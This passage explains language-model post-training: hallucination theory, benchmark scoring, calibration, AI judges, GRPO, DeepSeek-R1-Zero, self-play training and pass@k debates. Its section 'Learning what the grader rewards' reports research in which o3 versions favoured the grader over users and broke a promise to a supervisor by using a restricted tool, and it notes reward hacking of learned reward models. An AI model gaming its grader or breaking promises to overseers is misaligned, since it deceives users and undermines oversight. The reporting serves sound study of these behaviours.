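Ordinary fine-tuning changes both which plans a model chooses and how it writes an answer for a given plan. To keep the choice of plans close to what the model learned in pretraining, one method used a language model to tag each chunk of the pretraining text with details such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learned to predict the tags as well as the text. During fine-tuning, tags also preceded each example answer, but almost none of them counted towards the loss. The model therefore learned how to write an answer for a given plan with little pressure to change which plans it chose. When asked for a story, it first generates tags and then writes a story to match.

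In one example, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning wrote a story about a girl named Alice with a heart "as vast as the ocean". A model trained with the new method produced a tag for Baghdad and a story about a woman named Amira. Among the largest models, with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56 for variety. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 6.88, while the new method reduced it only to 8.30. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was nearly the same, at 62.4% and 62.3%.

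Developers can't add this method to a finished base model, because fine-tuning with tags did little when the pretraining text had none. It is also unclear how well the method would work for much larger models or after preference learning. Still, it shows that a model can be trained as an assistant without losing this much variety.

### Why a base model makes up facts

Language models make some false statements because they learn to predict misconceptions that people repeat in the corpus. They make others because they are bad at a task. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, perhaps because it reads tokens instead of letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make up some facts even if everything in its corpus were true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it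 to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A birthday is a useful example because it can't be inferred from other facts about a person. A model can learn a rule for multiplication, but a birthday has to appear in its training data. The model also learns from that data that a date usually follows a question about a birthday. It will therefore often produce a date even if it never saw the right one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

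The share of such facts missing from a corpus can be estimated from the facts that appear only once. Imagine someone who has read 1,000 birthday notices, of which 200 concern people who appear in no other notice. New people are evidently still turning up often, so about 20% of further notices will probably concern someone the reader has not met before. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. Kalai and colleagues use it to prove a lower limit on a base model's error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

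error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining should make it small. If the total probability of the model's likely answers were too high or too low, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the prediction loss, so training tends to correct this.

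Suppose a model learns from 100 million birthday examples, 20% of which give a birthday that appears only once. The second and third terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%. If δ is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Actual error rates can be higher, because a model may also fail to retrieve a fact it has read, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did when each person had only one biography.

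The proof compares generating statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A language model can serve as a classifier for this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections. So if no classifier could tell the true birthdays from the false ones, a well-calibrated base model can't generate only true ones.

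How much this explains depends on how arbitrary real facts are. The limit above assumes that they follow no pattern, but a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, and a drug's class gives a clue to its side effects, so a model can make better guesses about those. An earlier version of the theory also defined error strangely. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by defining errors as plausible falsehoods.

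Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some researchers that hallucinations are inevitable. They note that a program could answer questions from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make up a birthday, but it would predict text very badly. The inevitability therefore applies to base models, which are trained to predict text, while an assistant can hallucinate less by declining to answer.

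### When guessing pays

Assistants often guess when they don't know the answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

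They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 3, a model with probability p of being right expects:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.75. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper itself lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

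| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero in either column. Under the usual scoring, it never beats a guess.

Kalai and colleagues think that adding tests that penalize made-up facts, several of which already exist, will have little effect while the prominent leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. On those leaderboards, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so a developer who wants to rank first has a reason to release the model that guesses.

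The right penalty is also hard to set, because a wrong answer about a drug interaction does more harm than one in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching penalties to real harms is impractical, and say that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the question states it. A well-calibrated model could then do well at any threshold, answering fewer questions as the penalty rises.

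The mathematics of scoring is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how many of a model's confident errors scoring causes. Benchmark results affect training only indirectly, when developers keep the methods that raise the score. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, if the automatic check gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. Post-training also reduces some false statements, as it did for InstructGPT, and Kalai and colleagues agree that it makes common misconceptions rarer. Their explanation fits best when a model lacks a specific fact and could easily have answered "I don't know."

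### What post-training does to calibration

To decide when to say "I don't know", a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its probabilities less accurate.

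The formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift suggests why. Suppose a model can at best judge that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal solution multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by e², or about 7.4. The model would then choose the likelier answer 92% of the time, though that answer would still be right only 60% of the time. This is sensible if the only aim is to maximize reward, but the model's probability for an answer no longer matches the chance that the answer is right.

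The GPT-4 measurements cover one model answering four-option questions, so they are weak evidence about how today's assistants express confidence in a written reply. An assistant's stated confidence can also be unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave up correct answers under mild pressure even when they had stated high confidence in them.

Some information about uncertainty does seem to remain inside the models. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate, so a model can give a confident reply about a drug interaction even when its internal activity gives reason to doubt that reply.

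## Training with AI judges, automatic checks and self-made tasks

Several of the faults in the last section begin when people approve answers that they can't properly check. Having people compare answers is also slow and expensive. Developers have therefore given much of this work to other models and automatic checks, and some researchers have models write their own practice problems. All of these methods save human labour, but each still depends on something that people supply.

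### Models that compare answers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train an assistant to be harmless without having people label harmful answers. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. A model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using one principle and rewrote it, and the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Then a model read pairs of new answers along with a principle and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as they would have on human comparisons.

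Suppose the principle is to choose the answer less likely to damage someone's health, and the judge compares "No, viruses cause colds" with "Antibiotics can help if a cold lasts." If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, that number becomes the label. Whether the label is right depends on what the judge learned about antibiotics in its own training.

People wrote the principles, and they also supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The model that revised its answers had already learned from human feedback.

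Developers now use AI feedback for helpfulness too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. It judged each pair four times, with the order randomly swapped because a judge may favour an answer for its position. The developers averaged the four scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long, so that the reward model trained on these pairs would not just learn to favour length.

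Even so, the developers used the resulting reward model for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. They had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

More recent judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For the antibiotics question, one criterion might be that the answer mentions that viruses cause colds. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine AI judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric, about what guessing would achieve, and from 64% to 84% with one. The researchers had picked comparisons likely to cause these mistakes, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary ones.

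A rubric limits how much a judge can reward style, but it gives more influence to whoever writes it, often a specialist in the subject. A later section describes these specialists' work. A bad criterion also does harm, like the one in the last section that rewarded answers for not correcting the user.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need a judge, because an automatic check can score the answers. The score is usually 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the training program has to calculate how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A success on a problem that the model nearly always fails should count for more than a success on an easy one.

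The reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT handles this with an additional model, which predicts how much reward to expect. That model is typically about as large as the one in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

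advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two right attempts more probable and those of the six wrong attempts less probable.

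| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more attempts per prompt than other methods, because an attempt's advantage comes entirely from comparing it with the others in its group.

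In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt includes a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

GRPO works with any source of rewards. The DeepSeekMath team used a reward model, with 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 questions. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the reward comes from an automatic check instead, people no longer rate the answers, but somebody still has to provide problems with known answers or write the tests, and choose which kinds of problem to include.

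### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's developers then tried using only automatic checks to train a model to reason. They suspected that imitating human solutions might keep a model from finding better methods, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The developers gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning before its answer and mark where each began and ended. They rewarded it for correct results and for using the markers, but not for the content of its reasoning. They avoided learned reward models at this stage because they had seen models exploit them during long training.

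At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers took the most common of 16 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

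The model also gave much longer responses as training went on. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. In one solution, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the start of the problem. The phrase isn't evidence of a sudden insight, but going back over a problem can turn a wrong answer into a right one. GRPO then reinforces the whole attempt, including the word "wait".

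*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation, but the developers also influenced it. After 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The base model may also have picked up habits from pretraining text, such as checking its work. The next section looks at whether this kind of training adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

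R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since the rewards did not depend on whether anyone could follow it. The model was also limited in writing and answering general questions, which its training had not covered. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore began with thousands of example solutions in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this style "human-aligned", though the examples were not necessarily written by people.

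The developers also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

This made the model slightly less accurate, but the developers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. After this round of reinforcement learning, they used the model to generate many solutions and selected the best, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These solutions and material on other subjects made up about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. The last stage combined automatic checks with the reward models for helpfulness and safety.

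### Learning what the grader rewards

An automatic check rewards anything that passes it, so during training a model may learn either to do what its developers intended or to work out what the check rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the second from a late stage in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

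Usually the grader rewards what the user or developer wants, so both kinds of model behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming and that users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

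grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses that style when users prefer it

The contrast between the grader's preferences and users' preferences matters because, if the documents covered only the grader, a model might adopt the style the grader prefers after inferring that users would like it too.

The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap between the two changed comparatively little.

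They then tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that it couldn't complete its task without it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task | Documents stated that the grader rewards honesty |
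|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of them, so the documents about completing tasks hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about honesty made it keep nearly all its promises, despite the leadership's stated preference for finishing the task. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A model like this could pass an honesty test and still lie where it expects a different reward.

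To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

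These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the saved versions had no safety training. The upward trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have favoured one side in ways they did not notice.

### Models that set their own problems

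Training with verifiable rewards requires problems, and researchers have tried having models write those too. In 2025, Absolute Zero used a single model to write programming problems and solve them. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, explains that the system checked both the problems and the solutions by running code. A problem might ask what a short program returns for a certain input, and running the program gives the answer. Although the model trained only on code, it also became better at mathematics.

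R-Zero, another system of this kind, needs no such program. It trains two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them. The solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the model that writes problems gets this reward, minus a penalty for repetition:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

In R-Zero, the model that writes problems gets a reward of 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree. If nine agree, the reward is 0.2, because the problem is probably too easy. The solver then trains with GRPO on problems of medium difficulty and gets a reward of 1 whenever it gives the most common answer. If six of ten attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake. This risk is probably greatest on the problems R-Zero favours, where the solver's answers often differ.

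The Absolute Zero and R-Zero papers describe their systems as using zero data, meaning that nobody supplies problems or answers at this stage. But both systems start from a model pretrained on text that people wrote. Absolute Zero also needs software that runs code, and R-Zero needs a solver that is usually right when its answers agree.

Human-written test questions can also affect the result. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared several of these systems and stopped training each one when its average score on standard benchmarks began to fall. The benchmark questions therefore determined which version of the model the researchers kept, although they were not training data.

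It is harder to do without a checker when a task has no single right answer, as in creative writing. An AI judge can score the answers, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, point out that a model can then improve only as far as the judge can recognise improvement, and may learn to exploit the judge's taste in style. In their system, one model writes a question with a hint, and another answers with and without the hint. Training then treats the answer with the hint as the better one. The model that writes the hints gets a higher reward the less probable the hint makes the unaided answer:

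reward = average of [log p(token | question) − log p(token | question and hint)]

The researchers average over the tokens of the unaided answer and subtract penalties for long hints and repeated questions. A convincing but false hint could also make a correct answer less probable. Huang and colleagues prove that the method works in an idealised case, but they assume that answers with hints are usually better than unaided ones.

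### When self-training stops working

In most experiments so far, models that write their own training problems have stopped improving after a few rounds, although a model that could keep writing useful ones might improve without limit. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds.

| Study | Method and starting model | Improvement lasted until | What happened next |
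|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Round 4 | Accuracy levelled off, then fell from round 9 |
| Chu and colleagues | R-Zero and G-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Round 2 | Scores fell |
| Yu and colleagues | Training on a model's own answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Round 3 (from 45.3 to 50.6) | Small gains or losses |
| Chu and colleagues | J-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Round 10 | Training ended while scores were still rising |

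R-Zero peaked at round 2 in one study and round 4 in another, but the difference means little because the studies used different tests and training settings. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

One explanation is that the problems stop containing anything new. Wang and colleagues measured this by training a small language model on the problems and answers from one round and calculating its prediction loss on the next:

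new information = loss on this round's text − loss on the previous round's text

If the small model predicts the new text as easily as the old, the new round adds little. In the R-Zero experiment, this measure reached zero at round 3, while accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to fall at round 9. The researchers suggest stopping when the measure stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds in a row. Stopping can prevent a decline, but it doesn't provide new information.

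Mishra found that models also keep returning to familiar types of question. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but a model can avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. Mishra's system, Prism, sorts questions by meaning into 128 groups and gives a higher reward for questions from neglected groups. It scored highest on six of seven mathematics tests and beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on one of them. However, it uses about 12,500 problems from an existing mathematics dataset to define the groups, and Mishra accepts that the method is not fully free of data.

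Existing examples also helped models write more varied instructions in a study by Yu and colleagues. The study scored each set of instructions by estimating how many distinct kinds it contained. Without examples, the two highest-scoring of the four models compared reached 12.0 and 11.1. The best way of using a pool of 175 existing instructions raised the score to 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0.

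J-Zero, the system that kept improving for ten rounds, trains a judge alongside the models that write and solve problems. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. For example, the solver's answer ranks above one from the model that writes the problems, because only the solver has trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a problem also ranks above one written in a single attempt.

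Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these labels. It chose the solver's answer in 87.9% of the first kind of pair at the start, and in about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so most of the labels favoring it were probably wrong. In later rounds, it chose the assembled answer in between 70% and 80% of pairs.

The changing judge made the most difference on open-ended tasks, where J-Zero raised the average score from 9.58 to 20.81, compared with 16.37 for a version with a fixed judge. On tasks with checkable answers, J-Zero scored 54.38 and the fixed-judge version scored 52.72. Both versions started with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The title of the paper that introduced it credits "human-AI synergy" for its preference data, so even this zero-data system seems to have started with a judge shaped by human preferences.

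### Pretraining without natural text

All the systems above start from a pretrained model. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started with two untrained networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner trains to predict each program's output when run, one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which can stand for part of a text, an image or a sound.

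The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by adding random numbers, which teach the learner nothing. They instead compared the direction in which the learner's weights would need to change to predict the new output better with the direction in which they had changed over the latter half of its training so far. The generator's reward is high when the two directions match closely, which suggests that the output extends something the learner has already begun to learn.

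Within 512 rounds, the generator had written a program that produces the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. Random sampling of programs would take, on average, more than 53,000 rounds to find one. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input, and got almost all of them right after enough examples.

The more surprising result is that the learner became better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had trained on none of them. Its loss on each followed a regular curve as the amount of computation C increased:

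loss = E + A × C⁻ᵅ

Here E is the minimum loss, which more computation cannot reduce, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss falls. For English web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above the minimum. Published values for ordinary training on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to reductions of about 10% to 20%. The faster fall does not make self-play a better way to learn English, because the minimum should be higher for a model trained on no English. Training on artificial grammars designed to resemble language also worked better than self-play for both text and code.

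These experiments were small, using models with fewer than 25 million parameters trained on up to 34.36 billion tokens of program output. When the researchers then trained one of these models on real recordings, it needed 320 million tokens to finish learning, compared with 496 million for an untrained model. Its advantage in final accuracy was much smaller, and that token count excludes the computation spent on self-play.

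The researchers also shaped the training by designing the programming language and choosing the generator's reward after trying several others. They chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring how well the learner predicted samples of web text and human DNA. Real data therefore had some influence, although none of it changed the weights directly.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that recur in many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Self-play can teach a model the patterns, but the facts have to come from contact with that world. A learner trained only on the output of programs could discover the Fibonacci numbers, but it couldn't learn that viruses cause colds.

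## Whether later training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics, although nobody showed it worked solutions during that training. The training may have taught the model new mathematics, or it may have made the model more reliable at using methods it learned in pretraining. The same question applies to supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have argued about both cases since 2023, partly because they mean different things by "new ability".

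### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

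Researchers built LIMA by fine-tuning a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared one style. They used no preference learning or reinforcement learning.

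Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

These results show how little data it takes to produce answers that people like. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because many of the prompts asked for help such as advice or a travel plan, where being clear and well organized matters a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific examples worked much better on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts.

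A defender of the hypothesis could reply that 1,000 mathematics examples are also very few and might also only bring out what the model already knows. The argument can't be settled without distinguishing a capability from a format, and *LIMA* doesn't define either term.

### How much information adaptation needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the undefined terms with a length. For a given model, the complexity of a task at score δ is:

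C(task, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, training examples, or changes to the weights. The model itself and standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length. In these terms, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

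No method can calculate the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. One test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. A program that short cannot hold the English and arithmetic the problems require, so the model must already have contained most of what it used.

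The researchers also compared two smaller models with random, pretrained and post-trained weights. The best score they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. But reaching the pretrained model's best scores took programs of about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. After post-training, making a program longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly helped.

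So pretraining made good scores possible, and post-training made them easy to reach. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training also seems to have done more, since the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% with post-training and the best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. Reaching even 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training took a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's weights, so it is hard to call that adaptation superficial.

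These lengths are only upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. The developers of both models also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so part of the improvement may come from training for these particular tests.

### Giving a model many attempts

For reinforcement learning, most of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

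pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers average the chance of at least one success in k attempts over many problems. A high average at large k means that the model can solve most of the problems occasionally, even if it usually fails.

Training can raise a model's average success rate when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose its chance of solving one problem rises from 10% to 60% per attempt, and its chance of solving another falls from 1% to zero. Its average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

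Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems kept out of training.

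| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses the ability to produce some others. They argue that this happens because the model learns only from its own attempts, and an attempt very unlike its usual writing will nearly always fail. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions doesn't have this limit. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

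A smaller experiment fits the view that later training brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

With so many attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved. It isn't obvious how strict such a check should be. In one solution they print as an example of correct reasoning, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and the two arithmetic errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is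 right.

It is less clear that the base model sets a fixed limit. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model eventually overtakes the trained one, but the proof assumes that training takes probability away from the problem the base model was least likely to solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that training redistributes success among problems, and cites work in which longer training on more varied tasks let models solve new ones. The training run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

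### Getting past the base model

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, so the problems it most needs to learn from may have no effect on it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

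On three sets of mathematics problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. With each model counted separately, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

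This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can get past the base model's limit, at least as measured with 256 attempts. It doesn't show that rewards alone can do so, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. There were only 60 to 103 of these solutions per model, so reinforcement learning may have spread their effect to many other problems. However, Cai and colleagues compared their models only with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much the teacher's solutions would have achieved without reinforcement learning.

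### A few hundred words in each answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then had the base model write answers with various kinds of help.

In the most successful version, both models calculated their most likely next token at every step. If the two tokens matched, the program sampled a token from the base model; otherwise, it used the trained model's choice.

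| How the answer was written | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Opening with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself, much as "Okay" helped Olmo 3. Inserting "Wait" by rule hurt performance, although the trained model uses the word often, so pausing to check the work apparently helps only in the right place.

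These changes affect 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in an average answer, although the paper's subtitle calls them "a few decisions". In the successful answers the researchers examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Each replacement also becomes part of the text the base model continues, so it can affect everything that follows. Answers written this way were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

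With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its score at 256 attempts implies, because some of them help more when the base model's variety is kept. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

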